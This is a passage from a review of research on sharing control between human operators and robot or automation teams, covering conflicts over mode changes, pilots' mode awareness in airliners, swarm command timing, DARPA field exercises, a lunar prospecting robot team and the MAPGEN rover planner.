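Chiou and colleagues attribute this to a conflict for control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or edged past a box that was missing from the robot's map. The software classed these detours as poor progress and switched the robot to autonomous driving, and the operators switched it back. A delay of a couple of seconds between the software's changes did not prevent this, because each conflict lasted longer than the delay.

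The numbers of mode changes are consistent with this account. The software made an average of 3.4 changes per trial, and operators made about 11.7, compared with 9.1 when only they could change modes. The extra 2.6 changes would fit operators reversing about three-quarters of the software's changes. Trials in which the software made more changes also took longer, but this does not prove that the changes caused the delay, because the software may have changed modes more often when the operator was already struggling.

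Chiou and colleagues propose two remedies. The software could infer what the operator is trying to do, so that it would recognise a detour to read a sign. It could also negotiate changes of control, so that an operator could refuse a takeover in the middle of a manoeuvre. The assembly robots needed a similar feature, because their operators had no effective way to refuse a task.

This kind of conflict should be less common in a large team, because a supervisor with 200 robots can direct some of them closely and leave the rest to the software, which the operator of a single robot can't do. A team of four search aircraft falls between these cases. The risk is probably greatest when the operator is paying close attention to one aircraft, since its unusual path may look like a failure.

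### Who has the last word?

Jiang and Odom (2018), in *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams*, describe a disagreement about who should have final authority. Some designers hold that only the human should decide when the automation changes. Moray and colleagues argued that the automation must have final authority when time is critical.

Jiang and Odom propose that the robot decide whether to follow the human's command, seize control or give it up. They use a partially observable Markov decision process, which extends the MDP used in Electric Elves to cases where the software cannot be sure of the current state. A full model would include the human's beliefs about the robot, the robot's beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. Jiang and Odom avoid modeling these nested beliefs because every command passes through the robot, which can observe the command and plan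 from it.

However, a human's commands do not always show why the human gave them. In one of their examples, the robot takes over and moves to a new area if the human spends too long searching one place. The human might be staying there because they have just noticed a footprint, and would then probably take control straight back, as Chiou's drivers did.

One argument for letting software change modes is that people may not do so when they should. Jiang and Odom cite Baker and Yanco's observation that operators rarely change modes, even when it would improve performance. But when the drivers in the real building set the level of autonomy themselves, they changed modes about nine times in five and a half minutes. In the simulation, people who switched often under one arrangement also did so under the other, and frequent switching was unrelated to performance. Habit and preference seem to affect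 switching as much as need does, so an operator's failure to switch is weak evidence that the robot should take over.

The table compares the experiments in which both the operator and the software could change what the robots did.

| Study | Software's trigger | Task | Sample | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardin and Goodrich, second experiment | Supervisor identifies a backpack item, or a robot finishes its area | 200 simulated robots search for five people | 18 people | No idle robots, and faster classification than with operator-set autonomy | Slower classification than with system-set autonomy, and wasted travel when supervisors overrode robots |
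| Goodrich and colleagues, chase experiment | Robot has no command, gets stuck or meets an opponent | Three simulated robots chase three opponents | 11 people | More contact with opponents when idle robots wandered | Risk of unwarranted changes |
| Sellner and colleagues | Operator's expected time is shorter than the robot's | Three real robots assemble a frame | 2 operators, 40 mixed-initiative runs | About half the time and workload of manual control | Constant attention from the operator |
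| Chiou and colleagues, simulation | Robot moves towards its goal too slowly | One simulated robot drives through a maze | 16 people | Faster and less demanding than operator-set autonomy | More demanding than system-set autonomy |
| Chiou and colleagues, real building | Robot moves towards its goal too slowly | One real robot searches offices | 12 people | No significant gain over operator-set autonomy | More mode changes and conflict over control |

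## Experiments on operators losing track of what the automation is doing

Chiou's drivers noticed when the software changed their robot's mode, and they switched it back. If an operator misses a change, a command that suited the old mode may do something different in the new one. Much of the detailed evidence on this problem comes from airline pilots, each supervising one aircraft with many automatic modes.

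### What pilots knew about their own automation

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, which can fly a programmed route with little intervention. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. These percentages may be too high for pilots in general, because pilots who had been surprised had more reason to reply.

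In 28 reports, pilots described incidents in which the system had changed mode without a command. Most often, a pilot had selected a fixed rate of climb or descent, the airspeed had left its target range, and the system had switched modes to protect the aircraft. The rate of climb or descent could then change sharply without any action by the crew.

In another incident, the crew waited for a programmed descent that did not begin. Air traffic control had told them to level off at 29,000 feet, but they had left the original cruising altitude of 31,000 feet in the computer. The airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots before they worked out what was wrong.

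Sarter and Woods then had 20 volunteer pilots fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours of experience with this type of cockpit, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the main routine tasks, such as changing the route. The group did much worse on unusual situations and on questions about what the automation would do next.

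| Task or question | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 16 did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle, which would have pushed the power back up |
| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 5 named both, 12 named one and 3 named neither |
| Give the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew it |
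| Explain how to leave the automatic approach mode to avoid other traffic | 7 knew no method, and 7 more suggested at least one that would not work |

The researchers also cut off the simulated radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The guidance symbols vanished from the main display, but some pilots who were looking directly at it took several minutes to notice.

Sarter and Woods designed the scenario to expose gaps in knowledge, and for many items the pilots described what they would do instead of doing it. These figures are therefore not error rates for ordinary flights. Some pilots said afterwards that they could have held the throttles back by hand.

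Experienced pilots were less likely than trainees to make one common slip, entering a new target and then forgetting to activate a mode that would reach it. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots (p < 0.01). But the two groups differed greatly on only three of the scenario's tasks, so many gaps apparently remained despite experience.

In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (2000), Sarter and Woods repeated the exercise with the more automated Airbus A320. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. There also seemed to be a greater risk that pilots would intervene late, or not at all, when the system did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggest that the aircraft's greater autonomy and more closely linked systems may explain this.

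### Why pilots lost track

Sarter and Woods attribute most of the difficulties to weak feedback and to gaps in the pilots' understanding of how the modes work and interact. Indirect mode changes make both problems worse. One airliner, for example, had three ways to enter a descent mode that idles the engines and ignores programmed altitude limits. One was to select a lower altitude, but this worked only when the aircraft was close to its previous target altitude. It contributed to a crash at Bangalore, in which the crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact.

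Weak feedback also prevents people from correcting their mental models. If a pilot never learns that a mode has changed, the flight seems to confirm the pilot's mistaken idea of how the system works. Pilots who rely on a few familiar methods can also go years without running into the gaps in their knowledge. One participant said after the simulation, "I never knew that I did not know this."

Some pilots could state the relevant facts in the debriefing but had not used them during the flight. Training that only adds facts would not have helped them. Sarter and Woods recommend practice in managing changes between modes, repeated throughout a pilot's career because the difficult situations are rare.

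### A formal test for a misleading display

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control* points out that a mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently in different modes. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a formal test that compares the two sides before anyone uses the machine:

1. Describe the machine as a set of states and the events that move it between them, including automatic events such as timeouts.
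2. Describe the user's model in the same way, using only what the display and training tell the user.
3. Group the machine's states into classes that the user must be able to tell apart to do the job.
4. Run both models from the same starting point through every possible sequence of events. An event that the user cannot see changes only the machine's state.

The test checks for three faults. In an error state, the user believes the machine is in one class when it is in another. In a blocking state, an action can change the machine's mode in a way that the user's model does not include. The route into the airliner's descent mode is an example if the crew does not know about it. In an augmenting state, the user expects a change that the machine will not make. For instance, six of Sarter and Woods's pilots expected a second press of the approach button to cancel the approach mode.

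Suppose the operator of the hillside search tells aircraft 2 to pause on its way up the gully. It hovers, and the display reads "HOLDING". After 60 seconds without a command, the aircraft times out and becomes available to the team's planner, but the display still reads "HOLDING". The operator then presses "Continue".

| Event | Aircraft's state | Operator's model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator presses "Hold" | Operator hold | Holding for me | Match |
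| "Continue" before 60 seconds | Flying the operator's route up the gully | Flying my route | Match |
| 60 seconds pass instead | Waiting for a team assignment | Holding for me | Error state |
| "Continue" after 60 seconds | Flying to the ridge for the planner | Flying my route | Error state |

The test detects the fault as soon as the timeout occurs, while the aircraft is still hovering and nothing looks wrong. Telling the operator about the timeout would not be enough, because "HOLDING" followed by "Continue" could still have two results, and the operator would have to time every hold to know which to expect.

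Changing the display to "TEAM" after 60 seconds would let the operator tell the two states apart. The designer could also replace "Continue" with separate "Resume my route" and "Take a team task" buttons. Each button would then do the same thing before and after the timeout.

Busy operators are the most likely to return after the timeout has changed the aircraft's state. Suppose an operator has a constant chance of returning to a paused aircraft in each second, and the timeout is 60 seconds. If the operator takes 30 seconds on average to return, the aircraft will have changed state in e^(−60/30), or 14 per cent, of cases. If the average is two minutes, the figure rises to 61 per cent.

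Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, explain that formal verification can prove whether an appropriately scaled model has a desired property. Models of teams are harder to keep small enough. One aircraft with the four states in this example is easy to check, but four aircraft have 4⁴ = 256 joint states and 20 have about a trillion. Engineers can check each aircraft separately if the others cannot affect its mode, but the model has to include any connection through which one aircraft's failure changes the others' modes.

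A display can also pass the test and still mislead people, because the test assumes that users notice everything the display shows. That assumption was false for the pilots who overlooked the missing guidance symbols.

### When a swarm needs to be left alone

In a robot swarm, many machines follow local rules, such as matching their neighbours' headings. The operator has to keep track of both which behaviour the swarm is following and how far it has settled. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for situations where an operator may need to let the swarm stabilise before giving a new command. The fan-out formula assumes that a robot needs attention at regular intervals, but in these situations attention that comes too early can do harm.

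Suppose a swarm is aligning its headings, and the two most different headings are 40 degrees apart. If the operator orders the swarm forward and the robots stop adjusting, those two robots will be 68 metres apart after each has travelled 100 metres. If the difference in heading halves every ten seconds, waiting 30 seconds reduces it to 5 degrees and the final gap to about 9 metres. With a radio range of 50 metres, the early command could split the swarm.

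Walker and colleagues had people guide a swarm in search of targets. Communication delays affected their ability to find targets, and a predictive display helped remove the effect. The researchers also found evidence of neglect benevolence, in which a swarm can perform better if the operator waits before giving it a new command. Operators took advantage of this in two equally successful ways, which is a reason not to impose the same waiting time on everyone.

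*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines neglect benevolence and proves that it exists for a class of linear systems, in which the rate of change depends linearly on the state and the input. It also gives an algorithm for calculating the best time to issue a command.

A simple example shows how waiting can save time even in such a system. Suppose a swarm is moving along a line towards a goal 100 metres away, and its speed in metres per second is a tenth of the remaining distance. The operator now wants it 50 metres away instead. If the operator changes the goal immediately, the swarm slows as it approaches and takes

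ln(50) / 0.1 = 39 seconds

to come within a metre of the new goal. If the operator leaves the old goal in place, the swarm is still moving quickly and reaches the 49-metre point after

ln(100/51) / 0.1 = 6.7 seconds

The operator can then change the goal, and the swarm is already close enough. But an operator who misses that moment has to bring the swarm back.

In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (2015), Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues compared the timing of people's input with the calculated optimum in a task that involved changing a robot swarm's shape. People learned to approximate the best time, and displays showing the variables on which the robots were converging could improve their performance.

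### What would remedies cost?

Sarter and Woods proposed remedies in their 1993 report but did not test them there. Experiments described earlier tested some similar measures, though usually for another purpose. Each measure takes up the operator's time or delays the robots. The table gives invented figures for four aircraft that each change mode once every two minutes, or two changes a minute in all.

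| Remedy | Cost to the operator | Cost to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Announce each change | 3 seconds to take in each announcement: 10% of the operator's time | None directly |
| Ask consent for each change | 10 seconds to check each request: 33% | Each change waits for an answer |
| Show what each aircraft intends to do | A one-second glance at each aircraft every 15 seconds: 27% | None directly |
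| Delay each change by 20 seconds | None, unless the operator wants to object | Up to 17% of flying time, if the aircraft cannot do useful work while they wait |
| Limit each aircraft to one change every five minutes | 4%, if the software also announces the changes | An aircraft may stay in an unsuitable mode for up to five minutes |

An announcement helps only if the operator notices it. People noticed the alarm in Goodrich's maze experiment but sometimes missed Fong's small flashing light. Sarter and Woods suggest signalling mode changes by sound or touch because people's eyes are often busy. That should work well for one aircraft, but the operator of a large team of robots might hear alerts continually.

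Asking for consent is the remedy that demands the most work from the operator. If other tasks already occupy 60 per cent of the operator's time, consent requests raise utilisation to 93 per cent. In the simple queue model, the total time to wait for and receive an answer then rises from 2.5 to 15 times the time spent answering. Sarter and Woods object that checking every input with every member of the team defeats the purpose of sharing the work. People may also approve changes without examining them, or leave requests waiting, as most OPS-USERS operators sometimes did with new schedules.

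The swarm studies provide some experimental support for displays of intent, but the predictive and convergence displays both helped people control movement, which is different from recognising a mode. A person can also look at an indication without becoming aware of what it means, as Mumaw and Billman note in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*. A designer who measures only where operators look could therefore overestimate how well a display works.

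A delay longer than the couple of seconds in Chiou's experiment would give the operator more time to object, but would also slow the response to a lost aircraft. Nagavalli and colleagues suggest that software could calculate the best time to command a swarm. If the software also delayed the operator's command until then, the operator might think the command had failed and send another, unless the display showed that it was pending.

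Reducing the number of modes avoids most of these problems. Sarter and Woods suggest this as one way to improve mode awareness, but they recognise that customers want different features and that different conditions favour different methods.

### From one cockpit to four search aircraft

The error figures above come from pilots who each flew one simulated airliner. The swarm experiments involved many robots, but they tested when people should give commands, not whether people knew which mode the robots were in. Neither can establish how often an operator supervising four aircraft would be wrong about the mode of one of them.

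The explanation from the cockpit studies could still apply to a robot team, but only if the robots change modes without a direct command, the display makes those changes easy to miss, and the operators have gaps in their understanding that routine missions do not reveal. System-set autonomy and mixed initiative meet the first condition by design. The other two depend on the interface and training.

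The problem could be worse in a team, because the operator will often be looking at another aircraft when a mode changes. It could also be milder, because a small search aircraft may have only three or four modes, and an operator with four identical aircraft gets more practice with each mode than a pilot with one.

Sarter and Woods warn that stopping a simulation to ask operators about the situation can remind them of what they had forgotten. Asking operators to rate their own awareness is also unreliable, since those who have lost track may not know it. Sarter and Woods prefer to include events in which operators who know which mode the automation is in will act differently from those who don't.

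The timeout on aircraft 2 could provide such an event. Researchers could randomly assign operators to a display that always reads "HOLDING" or one that changes to "TEAM", then give them a reason to send the aircraft up the gully after the timeout. An operator who understands the mode will first take the aircraft back from the planner, while one who does not will press "Continue" and send it to the ridge. The researchers should also record how much of the gully and ridge the team searches, because a display that prevents every mode error could still distract operators too much from the search.

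## Field exercises with real robot teams

In the field, radio links fail and robots break without warning, whereas vehicles in a simulator drop out only when the researchers want them to. Field operators have often spent years with the system, while most operators in simulator studies have learned it that day. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran two series of field exercises that ended in 2021. OFFSET sent swarms into mock towns, and the Subterranean Challenge sent smaller teams underground.

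### One commander and a hundred vehicles

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the last of six OFFSET exercises, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Their team used small drones and ground robots to search buildings and find a high-value target. Coded tags represented people and hazards, and some could "neutralise" a vehicle, which then had to stop work until a medic revived it.

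A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed the vehicles with "tactics", such as surveying a building. The commander could specify the vehicles or let software choose nearby ones with the right equipment, and each vehicle planned its own route. The team also wrote a mission plan in advance, and the commander started its phases one by one.

On 16 November the commander had 91 real vehicles, 81 of them drones, and launched 74 in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, which the interface handled in the same way as real ones. The commander deployed 103 different vehicles, so at least 12 must have been simulated. In the largest deployment, two commanders shared 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles and used 110 of them.

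Adams told IEEE Spectrum that earlier studies found workload rose with the number of ground robots. Fan-out likewise assumes that each robot needs its own share of attention, but the OFFSET commander mostly dealt with groups. On 16 November, for example, eight tactics launched the whole first wave.

The commander made most deliberate changes to a running mission, issuing new tactics in response to new information. One commander noted that the interface had no real way to amend the mission plan itself. The vehicles handled narrower problems themselves. A drone with a low battery could swap with another, a neutralised ground robot drove to the medic, and a blocked vehicle tried to find a way out. The arrangement was therefore close to operator-initiated delegation, with some automatic replanning.

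The commander also had help from a colleague, who chose some of the tactics and passed them on by voice, and from others who changed batteries and watched for hazards. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team that formally divided the work among five roles. Its commander set objectives and modified the plan but did not directly command the swarm. "One person supervising a swarm" can therefore describe quite different jobs.

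### What overloaded the commanders?

Adams and colleagues estimated workload from the commander's body and voice. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded background noise. Neural networks from an earlier project converted these signals into estimates of cognitive, physical, speech and auditory load every five seconds. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual load with an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. The overall score was

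workload = 100 × (measured loads + average values for missing loads) / 70.4

where 70.4 is the highest total in the model. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

| Period | Vehicles available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve measured shifts | 17 to 190 | 377 of 12,181 (3.1%) |
| 11 November, 15:00 shift | 26, all simulated | 72 of 761 (9.5%) |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes | 91 real | 70 of 432 (16.2%) |
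| 16 November, rest of the shift | 91 real, 30 simulated | 57 of 1,216 (4.7%) |
| 17 November, noon shift | 30 to 125, in changing mixes | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) |
| 18 November, two commanders, one measured | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0 of 1,046 |

(The published overall figure of 3.2 per cent apparently comes from dividing by the 11,804 estimates in the normal range instead of the total.)

The number of vehicles does not explain this pattern. The shift with the highest overload rate used only 26 simulated vehicles and took place in a hotel conference room, where the team was sheltering from rain. The busiest 35 minutes came while important visitors were watching. The commander normally gave blocked vehicles time to free themselves, but intervened early that day to keep the swarm moving.

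The longest overload, 4 minutes 15 seconds, came on 17 November during repeated failures of the mobile network that linked the vehicles. Restarting the network also meant restarting every vehicle. Later in that shift, the commander launched the mission plan in strong gusts, and some drones began to fall almost immediately. The interface was not receiving the vehicles' positions, so the commander could not start calling the drones back until about six minutes after the launch. The other commander recalled a period when position data were at least 30 seconds old and the team was "flying blind".

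Losing one automated function could also overload a commander. The software that chose vehicles would assign real and simulated drones to the same tactic, so when only simulated drones were safe to launch, one commander had to go back to handling vehicles one at a time, picking out the simulated ones by hand. The commander knew that a mistake could endanger the safety crew, and felt "red lined".

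The 3.1 per cent figure could be too low or too high. The score used a fixed value for visual load, so a crowded display could not directly raise the score, although one commander judged vision to be the largest part of the work. The noise meter also failed often, and the researchers replaced its bad readings with random values based on the good ones. However, stress raises heart and breathing rates, and the physical-load estimate sometimes passed 60 when the commander was not active enough to explain it. Some of the recorded overload was therefore probably due to anxiety.

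### Two divisions of labour underground

In the Subterranean Challenge, teams of robots searched unknown tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces for objects and reported their locations. Only one person could direct the robots during a run, and only while they were in radio contact, so robots operated without human control for part of each mission.

*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes a team whose supervisor decided the strategy. The supervisor studied the shared map and gave each robot a task, such as exploring an area within radio range or travelling to the edge of the mapped ground and exploring from there. The robot then carried it out by itself. In the first competition event, the supervisor had told each robot where to go and how to get there, but the job gradually shifted towards coordinating the group.

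The team from CSIRO Data61, Emesent and Georgia Tech let the robots allocate most of the tasks. Robinson et al. (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, call this mode directed autonomy and report that it was the most effective during the challenge. The robots bid for each task, and the bids identified the robot with the best position and equipment for it. The robots also exchanged map data, so any robot could continue down a branch that another had left unexplored.

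If a robot breaks down halfway along a side tunnel, the CERBERUS supervisor has to notice the loss and send a replacement. With bidding, another robot can take over the tunnel while the supervisor is examining a photograph, but the supervisor may later be surprised to find that robot there. The competition did not settle which approach is better, because the two teams tied for the top score before CERBERUS was declared the winner, and they used different robots and sensors.

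### Scheduling the supervisor

Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, built an assistant called Copilot that scheduled work for both the supervisor and the robots. According to *NeBula* (2021), an overview of the team's system, Copilot treats the human as one more member of the robot team, to whom it can assign tasks. Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues (2022) explain in *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* why the team needed it. At the earlier Urban Circuit, a pit crew member had directed the operator from paper checklists. The rules then cut the staging-area team from ten people to five, including the supervisor, and Copilot took over the checklists.

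The version used in the finals works as follows:

1. The supervisor selects the robots, and Copilot generates their tasks. Each task has a duration, an earliest start, a latest finish and a list of tasks that must come first. Four robots need about 60 tasks for setup and deployment.
2. A planner arranges the tasks into a timetable. It replans at regular intervals, for example every 1.5 seconds, and whenever a task runs late or the supervisor changes strategy.
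3. If no timetable meets every deadline, Copilot relaxes some of them and, in critical cases, notifies the supervisor.
4. Copilot checks that each task can begin, runs it and checks the result. It retries a failed task several times before reporting the failure.

Suppose four robots each take five minutes to start up and then need a two-minute check by the supervisor. If all four start together, the last check ends at minute 13. Suppose the first robot then fails its check at minute 7 and has to restart. If the supervisor waits for it before checking the others, the last check ends at minute 20. If a planner moves the other three checks forward and returns to the first robot afterwards, the last check ends at minute 15.

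Copilot can change the supervisor's timetable, and the supervisor can change the strategy behind it, so the scheduling is mixed-initiative in the looser sense. The supervisor still had to approve sending a robot into the course. An earlier version had partly shifted the workload instead of reducing it. The supervisor had less to remember, but had to start most tasks, do parts of them by hand and confirm that they had worked, so the designers automated more of the steps.

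In one preliminary run at the finals, the team deployed six robots in 5 minutes 31 seconds. In the other preliminary run and the prize run, each of the first three robots took less than a minute to deploy. At the Urban Circuit, without Copilot, deployment had taken more than 5.5 minutes per robot on average. At that rate, deploying six robots would have taken more than 33 minutes of a 60-minute mission.

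A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but Copilot was not the only change. The team had also replaced an interface that made the operator switch between programs and computers, and had gained another year of practice. Kaufmann and colleagues did not measure workload, so the results do not show whether the supervisor found the job easier.

The new interface also let the robots send the supervisor more reports. Reviewing one possible find had taken about 90 seconds, and the redesign aimed for 15. The team could then lower the confidence threshold for reporting an object and have the supervisor check nearly six times as many reports in the same time. In the attention-scheduling models described earlier, answer time is taken as given, but here a better display shortened it.

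Both attention and communication limited team size. CoSTAR had tested up to 11 vehicles at once but preferred six in the competition, partly because robots returning from areas without radio contact had to send large amounts of data over a limited link.

### MOSAIC and the robot that broke before the final run

More recently, Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, tested a team for prospecting on the Moon. Its robots share a list of "points of interest", each of which combines a place with a job, such as exploring an area or measuring a rock. The operator can set one robot or the whole team to any of three levels:

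- **Mission level:** the robots choose points from the list and claim them. The operator can add, remove or prioritise points.
- **Task level:** the operator gives one robot a destination or triggers a particular behaviour, and the robot carries it out.
- **Driver level:** the operator steers the robot directly.

The operators mostly control how autonomous the robots are, but a robot can also initiate a transfer of control. When it reaches a rock, it can suspend its mission until people choose the exact spot to measure.

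The robots also have roles. Scouts explore quickly, and scientists carry heavier instruments to the places the scouts find. At least two robots should fill each role, so that losing one doesn't remove an ability from the team.

To choose a point, a robot takes the reward for the type of job and subtracts penalties for distance and battery use. It skips any point for which another robot has registered a higher total. Suppose a rock worth 10 is 40 metres away and a patch of sand worth 6 is 5 metres away. With a penalty of 0.05 per metre, the rock scores 8 and the sand 5.75, so the robot goes to the rock. With a penalty of 0.2, the rock scores 2 and the sand 5, so it goes to the sand. In the field test, the team gave the wheeled robot a high travel penalty because it had slipped on earlier days, so it favoured nearby points.

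The test took place in February 2025 in a wet, snowy quarry in Switzerland. The team had planned to use three scout robots and two scientist robots, but water damaged one scout during the first two days of the campaign. According to the abstract, the scout failed during the mission, but it was out of service before the final 40-minute run, which used four robots.

The lost scout was the only one that could detect rocks and propose them as targets, so the operator had to create the target points by hand. The remaining robots could still choose among those points, but a hardware fault had shifted the initiative for proposing them from the robots to the operator, even though no one had changed an autonomy setting.

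A software and network fault prevented a second scout from running its autonomous software for the first part of the mission. The operator used the robot as a mobile camera while trying to fix it. The wheeled robot had a less visible fault. Its software recorded it as planning for 80.8 per cent of the mission, although it was taking measurements for much of that time. An operator who trusted the recorded state might have interrupted a robot that was working normally.

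The operator was busy for 78.2 per cent of the mission, spending 31.4 per cent of it steering robots, 27.3 per cent monitoring and 19.5 per cent troubleshooting. Oberacker and colleagues report an "autonomy ratio" of 86 per cent, which is compatible with this workload because it describes the robots' time rather than that of the one operator they shared. Steering and troubleshooting took 50.9 per cent of the operator's time, or about 13 per cent per robot. If extra robots needed as much help and monitoring stayed the same, a fifth robot would raise the workload to 91 per cent and a sixth would push it past 100. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since a working rock-detecting scout would have saved the operator some effort.

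The robots completed 14 of 17 attempted measurement jobs, which the paper reports as a task success rate of 82.3 per cent. With so few attempts, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 57 to 96 per cent. Oberacker and colleagues recommend assigning one person to steering and adding an automatically managed queue of the operator's tasks, which would do some of what Copilot does. They also plan to decentralise the list of points, because the current design keeps it at mission control and depends on a working link.

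### Why exercises rarely isolate a cause

Field teams can seldom repeat a mission and change only the rule about who may alter the plan. During the OFFSET exercise, the weather, vehicles, plan and mock hazards varied between shifts, and the developers added tools to the interface.

The low workload measured on the OFFSET shift with two commanders is weak evidence that a second commander helps. Adams and colleagues measured only one of the two, who was never overloaded and felt that sharing the swarm made the work lighter. The other found it heavier because the two had to talk more and coordinate near the boundary between their areas. Network faults also left both commanders waiting for vehicles that would not launch.

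With only a few runs, it is hard to rule out chance. Suppose a team flies three missions under each of two arrangements, and all three under the first go better than all three under the second. If the arrangements were equally good, this would happen by luck one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to divide six missions into two groups of three. If the worst mission under the first arrangement instead fell just behind the best under the second, a result at least that favourable to the first would happen by luck one time in ten.

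The OFFSET results may also be hard to generalize because both commanders had helped develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. When the display failed to show a tactic on 17 November, the commander fixed it during the mission, which an ordinary operator probably could not have done. In the assembly experiments, newcomers were much slower than experts, even after training.

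Developers who report on their own systems also choose what to measure. Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", but they mainly measured workload, not how well the missions went. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that two of the system's developers, with colleagues' help, could direct about 100 real and simulated vehicles while their estimated workload usually stayed below the overload threshold.

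Robinson et al. compared human-robot teams with fully autonomous robots in 16 real-world missions. This design can test whether having a supervisor helps. Testing whether the supervisor or the robots should initiate changes would also require comparing supervisors who receive proposals from the robots with supervisors who do not.

Better records would help even without a comparison. In the shift with two commanders, the log did not record which one issued each tactic. If logs recorded who or what started every new tactic, battery swap and return to base, researchers could at least count how often the vehicles changed the plan and how often the commander changed it back.

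## Records from robots and planning tools in daily use

Some people share decisions with machines in their daily work, not just in field exercises. NASA staff used MAPGEN to plan the work of two Mars rovers, and robotaxis now send questions to remote staff day and night.

### How MAPGEN kept a plan consistent

The rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed in January 2004, and each needed a new plan every Martian day. According to Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, the ground team had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, choose observations and send commands. Scientists asked for more observations than a rover could make, to avoid wasting any of its capacity. A person called the tactical activity planner then used MAPGEN to fit in as many as possible.

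MAPGEN stored a plan as a network of times linked by constraints. Some constraints were permanent, such as the rule against moving the arm while the rover was driving. Scientists added others each day, such as a minimum of 30 minutes between certain atmospheric measurements. When two activities could not overlap but either could go first, as with driving and moving the arm, MAPGEN chose the order.

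Suppose a one-hour drive starts at 10:00 and a 90-minute arm measurement starts at 11:15. MAPGEN has put the drive first, and the measurement must end by 14:00. If d and m are the two starting times, then

m ≥ d + 60 minutes

m + 90 minutes ≤ 14:00

Together these give d ≤ 14:00 − 150 minutes, so the drive can start no later than 11:30. If the planner drags the drive's start to 10:45, the drive ends at 11:45 and MAPGEN delays the measurement until then. If the planner drags the start toward 12:00, it stops at 11:30. Bresina and colleagues call this a constrained move.

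After the drive moves to 10:45, the measurement could start at any time from 11:45 to 12:30. MAPGEN chooses 11:45 because it tries to stay as close as possible to the previous schedule. This keeps the planner's earlier choices in place unless they break a constraint.

A constrained move preserves the order that MAPGEN chose, so it cannot put the measurement before the drive. To reorder them, the planner used a "super-move", which suspended MAPGEN's ordering decisions until the move was complete. The permanent rules and the scientists' constraints still applied.

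### Which automatic functions did planners use?

MAPGEN had three automatic planning functions. "Plan all" built a complete plan from the requested observations. "Plan selected goals" added a chosen group of observations to the existing plan, and "place selected goals" tried to put a single activity near a time the planner had chosen.

"Plan all" produced nearly optimal plans by number of observations, but planners rarely used it. They had to defend each plan at a meeting where scientists and mission specialists criticised it, and a plan built in one step was hard to explain. "Plan all" also ignored preferences that were not in the software, such as which observations would be least painful to cut. One OPS-USERS operator had a similar complaint.

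Planners often added observations in small groups instead. The result was similar to that of "plan all", but the planners understood the plan as it grew and had a complete version ready at almost any time. To keep the wait short, MAPGEN limited the effort it spent on each activity according to its priority, and dropped the activity if it exceeded the limit. So it could reject an observation that a longer search would have fitted in.

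The developers saw planners work this way in real operations, so these habits are better evidence about working practice than a half-hour session with volunteers. But the approval meeting gave planners a strong reason to prefer small steps. An operator who has just lost one of four search aircraft has no such meeting, and might prefer a complete plan that arrives in a second.

Bresina and colleagues also say that MAPGEN did not actively ask for the user's help and built plans only on request. This supports Jiang and Arkin's decision to class it as disjoint, even though it is labelled mixed-initiative. MAPGEN did move other activities without being told to, but only in response to a person's edit. Because people directed the planner, its record cannot establish how they would respond to one that proposed changes unprompted.

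In *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, Bresina and Morris (2007) call MAPGEN a success after more than two years of rover operations and discuss its lessons under the headings of task, control and awareness. Those lessons influenced M-SLICE, the ground system then planned for the next rover mission, the Mars Science Laboratory.

NASA has since extended the idea to astronauts who schedule their own work. Its Playbook tool, separate from the delegation interface of the same name, has supported crews in simulated missions on Earth. Zheng et al. (2023) report that only one person aboard the International Space Station had used it for self-scheduling by then, although its developers expect mixed-initiative scheduling to become the default during missions.

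### Asking whoever is nearby

MAPGEN's users could spend hours on one rover's plan, but Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots needed much quicker help. Stephanie Rosenthal, Joydeep Biswas, Manuela Veloso and others developed these wheeled robots, which escorted visitors and carried objects around university buildings. The robots had no arms, so they asked people nearby to press lift buttons or load and unload things. By November 2014, four CoBots had travelled more than 1,000 kilometres in total.

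CoBots ask passers-by for help, so two robots waiting at different lifts do not compete for the same helper, and adding robots does not necessarily create a queue. But a robot that reaches a lift at night may find nobody to ask, and passers-by can help only with things that anyone in the building can judge. A company that needs trained helpers at all hours has to employ them, and its robots then share a limited staff.

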